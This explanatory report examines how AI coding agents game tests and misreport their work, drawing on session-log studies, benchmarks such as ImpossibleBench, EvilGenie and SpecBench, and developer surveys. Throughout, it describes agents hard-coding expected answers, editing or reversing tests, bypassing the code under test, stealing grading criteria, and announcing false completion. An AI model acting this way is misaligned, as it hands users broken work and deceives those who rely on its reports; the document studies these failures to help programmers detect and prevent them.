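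The researchers sorted checks by their form. A line that compares a result with a value, such as `assert is_prime(9) == False`, counts as strong. By their definitions, `assert not is_prime(9)` tests the same thing but would count as weak because it compares no value. The rigged version, `assert is_prime(9) == True`, would count as strong. The researchers acknowledge that finding an equality check doesn't show that it checks the right thing.

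They also had no pull requests by people to compare with. Milanese and colleagues did, and found that people's new tests lacked an assertion more often than agents' did. So there is good evidence that agents write many weak tests, but not that they write more of them than people do.

Banik and colleagues suggest that training may teach agents to produce what a test looks like, with the right files and function names, without working out what the program should return. This is the optimization reading applied to weak tests, and the pull requests can't confirm it. The researchers also found that agents wrote strong checks in 24.9% of the changes when the task was about testing, but in only 18.2% when it was to add a feature. Whatever the cause, programmers may get better tests by asking for them as a separate task.

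### What programmers catch first

Both studies examined code that a programmer had already had a chance to inspect. Vincent stopped Claude before it could delete his tests, so a pull request from that day would have contained no trace of the attempt. Milanese and colleagues used only merged pull requests, which leaves out everything that reviewers rejected. Merged code is useful for finding harm because it contains the rigging that nobody caught, but it undercounts how often agents try. The figures for people have the same problem, since a programmer who comments out a failing test and restores it an hour later leaves no trace in the merged code.

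Session logs give a closer record of what happened because they contain the programmer's requests, the agent's replies and many of the commands it ran, including work that was later thrown away. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits.

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, using logs that programmers had made public. They looked for "misalignment", which they defined more narrowly than AI safety researchers usually do, as a breakdown that became visible when the programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched the logs for such episodes. A second pass discarded nearly half of its findings for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

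The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, typically by announcing success too early. The episodes cover only occasions when something had gone wrong, so the share of all sessions could be quite different. Agents more often broke an explicit instruction (38.33% of episodes) or misread what the programmer wanted (26.95%). An episode could involve more than one of these problems.

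A rigged test could appear under several of these headings. Editing a test file that the user had put off limits would count as a broken instruction, adding a special case to pass the test would count as faulty code, and reporting "Fixed the primality check" afterward would count as a false report. The researchers had no separate category for test rigging, so it could make up a large or small share of their totals. Their definition also excludes any rigged test that the programmer didn't notice.

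Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked agents' claims against the session log up to each report, whether or not the user had objected. They took sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection that had also supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data, and selected one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more.

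That rate is high, but it covers more than false completion reports. The 162 include any report with even one bad claim, such as a wrong count of files or an unproven explanation of a bug, and the researchers could judge nearly six claims per report on average. They caution against treating the figure for their sample as an estimate for the whole collection.

### Looking for rigged tests in the examples

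Neither group gives an example of a rigged test. Tang and colleagues describe seven episodes in detail, one for each type of problem. In the one about tests, which is nearly the reverse of rigging, a user asked for more test cases and the agent wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the function returned 1936. The test failed, and the researchers attributed the failure to a mistake in the test. Their example of a false report isn't about tests. The agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the user's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column.

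Two of Yang and colleagues' examples come closer. In the first, an agent ran a linter, a tool that checks code for errors and bad style, and kept only the lines containing "Checked" from its output. It then reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error. Filtering the output could hide a failure, as weakening a test does, but the agent hadn't changed any test, and nothing in the example suggests that it meant to hide a failure.

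In the second case, an agent had to repair a plugin that froze at startup. Its test of the repair was weak because it used a mock in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the plugin froze again.

Many false reports did not involve a rigged check. In one case, 225 tests really had passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project. A programmer who guards only against rigged tests would miss that kind of false report.

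The researchers' categories don't show how many cases involved rigging. They classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 21 (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. But if an agent weakened `test_nine` and then falsely claimed that the function worked, that claim would fall into the larger group.

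### Whether false reports became more common

In the logs collected by Tang and colleagues, misalignment became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, falling by roughly 0.8 episodes per 100 user messages each month. But a growing share of the remaining episodes involved a false report.

A growing share doesn't have to mean more false reports. If 100 episodes include 20 false reports, and a year later 50 episodes include 13, the share has risen from 20% to 26% while the number has fallen. (These numbers are invented.)

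A change in tools may also have contributed to the rise. Later months contained more sessions with agents that run in a command-line window, such as Claude Code. False reports made up 26.66% of those agents' episodes, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. Within each kind of tool, the share still rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The evidence that agents became more prone to false reports is therefore weak.

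The researchers found firmer evidence that faulty code made up a shrinking share of episodes. They suggest that training may reward correct code more effectively than honest reporting, because correctness can be tested and is easier to score. That would fit the view that training rewarded the wrong thing, but changes in the models, the tools or the people who published logs could also explain the pattern.

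### Lost time and lost trust

According to Tang and colleagues, the only harm to the programmer in 90.50% of episodes was extra effort or lost trust. Nearly all the others caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. The damage was hard to undo in only 11 episodes (0.07%), such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

These figures don't settle whether test rigging is an ordinary defect, though someone who thinks it is could cite them. The researchers put effort and trust in a single category, so the 90.50% doesn't show which one programmers lost. Severity was also the hardest thing to judge, and the model's labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. Session logs also can't show damage that appears later. If a colleague picks 15 as a prime number a month after the merge, that happens in a different session, possibly with a different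 agent.

The low rate of damage also depended on people paying attention. Most logs ended without showing whether anyone had solved the problem. Among those that did show a solution, 91.49% of the solutions came after the programmer objected, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself without an objection.

Yang and colleagues measured the effort more directly, in 286 cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. Dealing with it took another 4.29 user messages and 12.71 minutes on average. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than half an hour. These times include only the minutes when the agent was responding or running commands. They leave out the gap between an agent's reply and the user's next message, when the programmer might be reading code, trying the program or away from the computer. The programmer's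 own time could therefore be well above or below the recorded figure.

A language model labeled 40.28% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Some of that gap is expected because the researchers chose cases that contained a complaint. But after they removed each user's first challenge, 30.71% of the remaining messages were still labeled dissatisfied.

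This is the closest that either session study comes to measuring lost trust, but it is indirect. A programmer whose software doesn't work may be unhappy even when the agent has admitted that it doesn't work. One dissatisfied user wrote "still failing in CI", meaning on the server that runs the project's tests, but kept cooperating with the agent and offered to move the work to a Windows machine to help find the cause. It would be better to compare messages sent after an honestly reported failure with messages sent after a concealed one. The researchers instead compared the cases with ordinary sessions, so the extra dissatisfaction could come from the false report, the broken software or both.

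Their work suggests that checking an assistant's reports could take less effort. They built a detector that compares a report with the session log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 agent users from August and September 2026, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Although 83% said agents had lightened their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents reported both.

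Doubts about the agent's value were also more closely associated with problems in its work than with supervising it. For 11 of the 12 problems, developers who encountered them more often were less likely to consider agents worth the money. Only one of the ten supervision activities had a similar association. The correlation was fairly weak (−0.26) for the researchers' example, output that looked right but was wrong. People who are already unhappy with a tool may also remember more of its failures.

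The researchers also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability and 35% mentioned being able to see what the agent was doing and why. One developer would give an agent far more freedom if it could hardly cause "a large, silent failure." That answer combines the defect and trust readings, since the developer wanted both less damage and failures that are easy to see. But the survey covered only current users, so it missed people who had given up on agents, the group in which the most serious loss of trust would show.

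### Why use grew while trust was low

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys the profession every year. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The same article also puts trust at 29%, down from 40% in earlier years. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) led with the contrast between rising use and falling trust.

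Use of agents in particular kept growing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a rise from 31% of developers in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Lack of trust was still common that spring. In a short survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), it was the main obstacle to learning with AI, named by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

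More than 30,000 people took the next full survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published on 6 October. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by a company that trains programmers, hints at a recovery in trust by promising to show "where confidence is growing". But in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% said they were not happy at work and 22% said they were. That question covered the whole job, so the answers can't be attributed to AI.

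These surveys don't reach a random sample of programmers. As Our World in Data points out, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who had replaced the site with an AI assistant may have been less likely to see the invitation.

The question about trust also concerned accuracy, which depends on a tool's ability rather than its honesty. A programmer can doubt an agent's code but believe its report of which tests failed. The most common frustration in 2025, output that was almost right, was likewise a complaint about quality. So the 46% who distrusted AI tools weren't necessarily accusing them of dishonesty, and it's possible that few of them had ever seen a rigged test.

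In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, explains the gap by saying that developers experiment with AI because its promise is high, but their confidence in its reliability hasn't kept up. His company advertises its data as a way to increase trust in AI, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Experimenting also doesn't fully explain why 47.1% of respondents were already using the tools every day in 2025.

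A simpler explanation is that a tool can be worth using without being trustworthy. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. An agent does it in 5 minutes and the programmer spends 15 checking the result, but one result in three is useless and the programmer has to do the task by hand after all. The average is 40 minutes (20 plus a third of 60), so the agent saves a third of the time. A programmer with this experience has good reason to say they distrust the agent's accuracy and to keep using it.

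Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that rigged tests get half of the bad results past the check, and that each of these later takes three hours to find and repair. One task in six still needs an extra hour, which adds 10 minutes to the average, and another one in six takes three extra hours, which adds 30. With the original 20 minutes, the average is back to an hour, so the assistant saves no time. Programmers can use an assistant they distrust only as long as their checks work, so a rigged test can do more harm than an ordinary bug of the same size.

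A programmer may not notice that the time saved has been lost, because the repair comes weeks later and looks like a separate problem. People can also misjudge how much time they save. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an earlier experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer when using the tools. The 83% who reported a lighter workload were also describing their impression.

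Some programmers had little choice about using the assistants. One respondent to the same survey complained that the agent added more work than it saved, then wrote, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Such pressure would raise use without raising trust, and might even lower average trust among users by bringing in doubters who had stayed away. The gap between weekly and daily users in the spring fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people came to trust a tool as they used it more.

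Low trust didn't always lead to close supervision, either. Developers in the survey gave agents a high degree of independence in testing more often than in any other activity (53%, compared with 34% for planning). When reviewing an agent's code, 38% relied on automated tests, but passing those tests shows much less if an agent wrote or edited them without supervision. Half also admitted to sometimes approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

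## Whether instructions, restricted access and newer models stop it

Developers who let an agent work unsupervised can try to prevent test rigging by writing stricter instructions, locking or hiding the test files, or switching to a better model. How well these remedies work is also evidence about what causes the rigging. If it is an ordinary defect, clear instructions and more capable models should remove most of it. If training rewarded it, it should persist despite instructions, or fade on easy tasks and reappear on harder ones.

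A company that fixes the training tasks that can be rigged should get a model that rigs fewer tests, so a falling rate fits both the defect reading and the modest claim about training. Rigging that continues despite clear instructions is more useful for deciding between them.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built *ImpossibleBench* in 2025 to make rigging unmistakable. They took programming tasks with tests and changed the tests to contradict the written task. Their own illustration happens to use `is_prime`. The task still asks for a function that recognizes primes, but one test now reads:

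```python
def test_seven():
    assert is_prime(7) == False
```

Seven is prime, so a correct function fails the test. The agent has instructions to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. If all the tests pass, the agent has disobeyed, and nobody has to judge its motives to count the case.

That change is the "one-off" kind, which alters a single expected value. The special case `if n == 7: return False` passes the altered test. The "conflicting" kind keeps the original assertion and adds a contradictory one, so `is_prime(7)` must be both True and False. An ordinary special case can't satisfy both, so the agent has to edit the test or do something stranger, such as counting calls and giving a different answer the second time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did that in one database task, and GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text.

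The researchers made both kinds of change to 103 hard contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection and to 349 repairs of real Python projects from SWE-bench. A Claude model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the project's real fix or with no fix at all. They had no standard solutions for the contest problems, so they could not check those altered tests this way.

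On the one-off SWE-bench set, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the one-off LiveCodeBench set, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. LiveCodeBench's contest problems also used a simpler setup, with no tools for editing files, so the gap in GPT-5's results can't be attributed to the problems alone.

None of these figures measures how often models rig tests in everyday work. Suppose one task in 200 has a wrong test (an invented number). A model that rigs 76% of those would rig fewer than four tasks in 1,000. It might also rig tests on solvable tasks, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Estimates of the everyday rate should come from the pull requests and session logs of real projects, though those records are incomplete.

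Some of the passes are also less sinister than "cheating" suggests. In one task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired the program correctly, ran the tests and found that one of them made no sense. It reversed that test's assertion, although it had been told to stop and leave the tests alone. According to the review copy of *ImpossibleBench*, its final summary stated that it had changed the test because the test was wrong. A programmer could fairly complain that the model disobeyed instructions, but could hardly accuse it of misreporting what it did.

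### What a stricter prompt changes

The strongest evidence for the defect reading comes from GPT-5. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench set, strict instructions to stop and explain when a test is wrong cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Just removing the request to pass all the tests left the rate above 85%. GPT-5 needed instructions for what to do when it couldn't succeed, which may be why Vincent's one line ranking two bad outcomes seemed to help him.

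The stricter wording didn't noticeably reduce the models' scores on the original, solvable problems. If that held everywhere, test rigging would be easy to fix.

Strict instructions had much less effect on more realistic work. In the conflicting SWE-bench set, they lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Under the strictest prompt, o3 still rigged a third of the contest problems. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an informal comparison on LessWrong, also found that o3 reward hacked far more than the other models, often after being told not to. The optimization reading predicts this behavior, which also fits the later finding that training had made versions of o3 more attentive to a grader's wishes.

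The same comparison found that small changes in wording shifted the results a good deal, and warned that such tests are "noisy and easy to game." A company could lower its published rate of rigging by choosing a favorable prompt. If a user adds a sentence to the prompt and sees the rigging stop on one project, that may be weak evidence that the sentence will work on another.

### Locking the tests, hiding them and letting the agent stop

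*ImpossibleBench* provides some support for Anthropic's later advice to block edits to test files. The researchers made the tests effectively read-only by restoring the originals before scoring, so editing them didn't help the agent. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly rigged tests by editing them, and the agents still did well on the solvable tasks. But protecting test files doesn't stop an agent from writing code that special-cases a test input, such as `if n == 7: return False`, and the OpenAI models, which used a wider range of methods, had other ways to pass.

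Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero. An agent can't tailor its code to a false expectation it can't see, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to accept unexpected input. Performance on the original tasks also fell, probably because tests include legitimate requirements that the description leaves out. Hiding the tests also removes feedback that agents use to find their own mistakes.

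When agents could submit repeatedly and were told what had failed, their average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their rate of rigging on the conflicting set also rose, from 33% to 38%. Anthropic likewise reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned to special cases after honest attempts had failed.

The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the session. On the conflicting SWE-bench set, GPT-5's rigging rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on solvable tasks. Strict wording had reduced the rates far less on the same set. Much of these two models' rigging seems to have depended on having no acceptable way to give up, and a programmer can provide one by adding a sentence to the instructions.

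Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to the offer. Locked files worked on Claude and permission to stop worked on the OpenAI models, but no single remedy worked on every model. This makes it harder to explain the behavior with one cause. *ImpossibleBench* does not settle what causes it, but notes that the differences between companies' models make scale alone an unlikely explanation. Differences in training are an obvious possible cause.

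Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. This is a reason to enforce restrictions where agents can't bypass them, as the researchers did when they restored the tests themselves.

### Newer models on problems they can solve

Because most tasks that programmers assign can be done honestly, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested models mainly on solvable problems. The researchers first published the benchmark in November 2025 and later added newer models. They made rigging easy by letting each agent edit everything in its folder, which contained a hard contest problem, a file for the solution, the tests and the script that ran them. To catch rigging, they withheld up to 30% of the tests without telling the agent, used language models to look for suspicious cases, and checked those cases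 by hand.

On 145 clear problems, Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers once, Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) three times and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) never. Claude Code was much more likely to submit what the researchers call a heuristic solution, which handles some inputs properly and guesses or takes shortcuts on the rest. Such a program might work through small numbers and return 0 for every large one. These made up 20.7% of Claude Code's answers, and three of them passed tests that Claude Code had never seen, so hiding tests doesn't catch every such program.

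The agents hard-coded answers more often on nine problems with faulty tests. Suppose a task asks for any prime between 10 and 20, but the test accepts only 13. A correct program that returns 11 will fail. On problems of roughly this kind, Codex hard-coded answers in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents reliably, but the agents almost never hard-coded answers to sound problems. This large difference suggests that programmers can prevent some rigging by repairing their tests.

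Gabor and colleagues then ran ten models in the same setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for rigging the clear problems, so the complaints of early 2025 were about an unusual model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini rigged the faulty problems more often than it did. They found no significant trend over time across all the companies, but Anthropic's newer, more capable reasoning models rigged less often than its earlier ones.

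Anthropic's own figures fall too. Gabor and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives results on coding tasks that Anthropic picked for being easy to rig. Claude Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests in 5% of cases, and an automated classifier flagged 14%. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. Anthropic keeps the tasks private and says little about the classifier, so it is unclear whether the classifier would count a program that merely cuts corners. That matters because in *EvilGenie* a judging model flagged 4.5% of Sonnet 4's attempts as strict reward hacking, but 25.3% when it included heuristics. Still, *EvilGenie* provides outside support for the improvement, since it found no strict reward hacking by Sonnet 4.5.

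Gabor and colleagues add a caution about the optimization reading. They kept the same problems while the models improved, so newer models may instead rig tests on harder tasks. In an invented example, an older model can't solve 50 of 100 problems and rigs the tests for 10 of those, while a newer model can't solve 10 and rigs the tests for 2. The overall rate falls from 10% to 2%, but each model rigs the tests for one in five of the problems it can't solve. A programmer will see less rigging on the same work, but may see no improvement after giving the newer model harder work.

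Results for a later Claude model show how much the choice of task matters. METR reported, in a passage that Rogero quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. That is far above the 1% for Sonnet 4.5, though it comes from one set of tasks, and early versions of benchmarks often have faults.

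### Larger programs

If rigging moves to harder tasks, it should grow with the size of the project. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 projects, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent saw a written specification and tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, such as a database query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. A program that met the specification would pass both sets. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one and called the difference the reward hacking gap.

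Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeded, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

The measure's name makes these results sound more like cheating than they are. In one database, each kind of query worked alone, but the parts shared too little information to work together. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate, and it is much like what a weak programmer writes under a deadline. Deliberate exploits were rare, so most of the gap between visible and hidden test results supports the view that the problem is a defect rather than cheating. The gap was also smaller with better models,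 which supports the same view.

The clearest exploit was a C compiler written by Codex. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and built a 2,900-line table for looking up the right output for each program. Like `return n in (2, 7)`, the table hard-coded the expected answers. The compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier version from the same run had been a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program running the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table. Selection by score favored the fake even though nobody was training the model. A team that has several agents attempt a task and automatically keeps the attempt that passes the most tests would make the same mistake.

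Adding more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. Tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 for the database, since the agent could now see what it had been getting wrong, but more tests widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when the agent is capable of the work but lacks information, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

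They also cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Better models usually come with more reinforcement learning, and the two may have opposite effects on the exploit rate, which would explain why Gabor and colleagues found no overall trend.

A strong agent with a clear specification can avoid the problem altogether. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent's finished programs passed the hidden tests in every case. But the tests it had written for itself missed a fault the researchers planted, which tied certain records to a login session instead of to the user. Only a separate verifier caught it. The researchers warn that their capable agent and precise specifications may have suppressed the other failures, and that measuring those would require tasks on which the agent fails.

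### Passing fair tests without delivering the work

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found in *Building to the Test* that agents' work can go wrong even with fair tests that the agents can't read, which should leave little room for rigging. At Microsoft, they asked agents to rebuild a data table written for one web toolkit as a reusable library for another. A library is a package of code that other programs can call. It shows nothing on a screen by itself, so the 222 tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. Some agents could run these tests while they worked and see each test's name and whether it had passed, but not its code.

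Many of those agents put the working behavior directly into the demonstration page, and the library behind it was missing or unused. It is as if a page correctly told a visitor that 9 isn't prime, while the `is_prime` function that other programs would import did nothing.

| Model and instructions | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access to the tests | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
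| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with a warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with a looser prompt | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access to the tests | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests with a warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests with a looser prompt | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

The warning described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In all three Claude runs with the warning, Claude built a sound library, but GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in both runs in which it used the tests. In its third run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, built a real library and scored 161. The researchers confirmed the diagnosis by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. When the researchers made the same change to a Claude library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

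The study ran a single task three times in each condition, so it can show that this happens but not how often. Its results complicate the advice to give an agent tests to run. Agents with tests scored almost perfectly, but most of them delivered something that nobody could reuse, whereas agents without tests delivered incomplete but usable libraries.

Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents really passed them. They consider lack of integrity and lack of competence as possible explanations. One agent planned to build "only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew what it was doing. Yet agents also announced complete libraries that their code didn't contain, as if they hadn't noticed. One reported "222 passed" and said it had finished the sorting and selection features, when everything was in a single 1,758-line file and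 there was no library. Either way, the user received a false completion report, so the trust reading applies here even without a rigged test. The researchers leave open whether training on test scores produced the habit.

### The models of late 2026

By December 2026, the best models rarely cheated on at least one broad test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*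 (InternetUA, 2026).

The scenarios include shortcuts other than test rigging, so these scores are not rates of test rigging alone. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that companies can't train on them, which makes the low scores more convincing than a company's own figures.

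Cheating rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% are hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models trained by reinforcement learning must cheat. They fit the modest claim about training well, because companies that train differently would get different results. They also give practical support to the view that cheating is a defect, since programmers can avoid much of it by choosing another model. A recent release date is a poor guide to which model cheats less. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released on 12 November, cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0%.

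The news coverage drew a larger conclusion. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats the strong claim almost word for word, but a table of cheating rates on ordinary tasks can't establish it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported in July that five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute thought the training methods mattered as well as the models' capability.

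Low cheating rates for a single agent may also not hold for agents working in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

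Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new work. When given a fresh problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. No training took place between the two problems, so the difference came from what the agents had read, not from their general ability or past rewards. A team can control what its agents read, so a programmer who finds `if n == 7` in one agent's work would do better to remove it from the shared record than to leave it marked as rejected.
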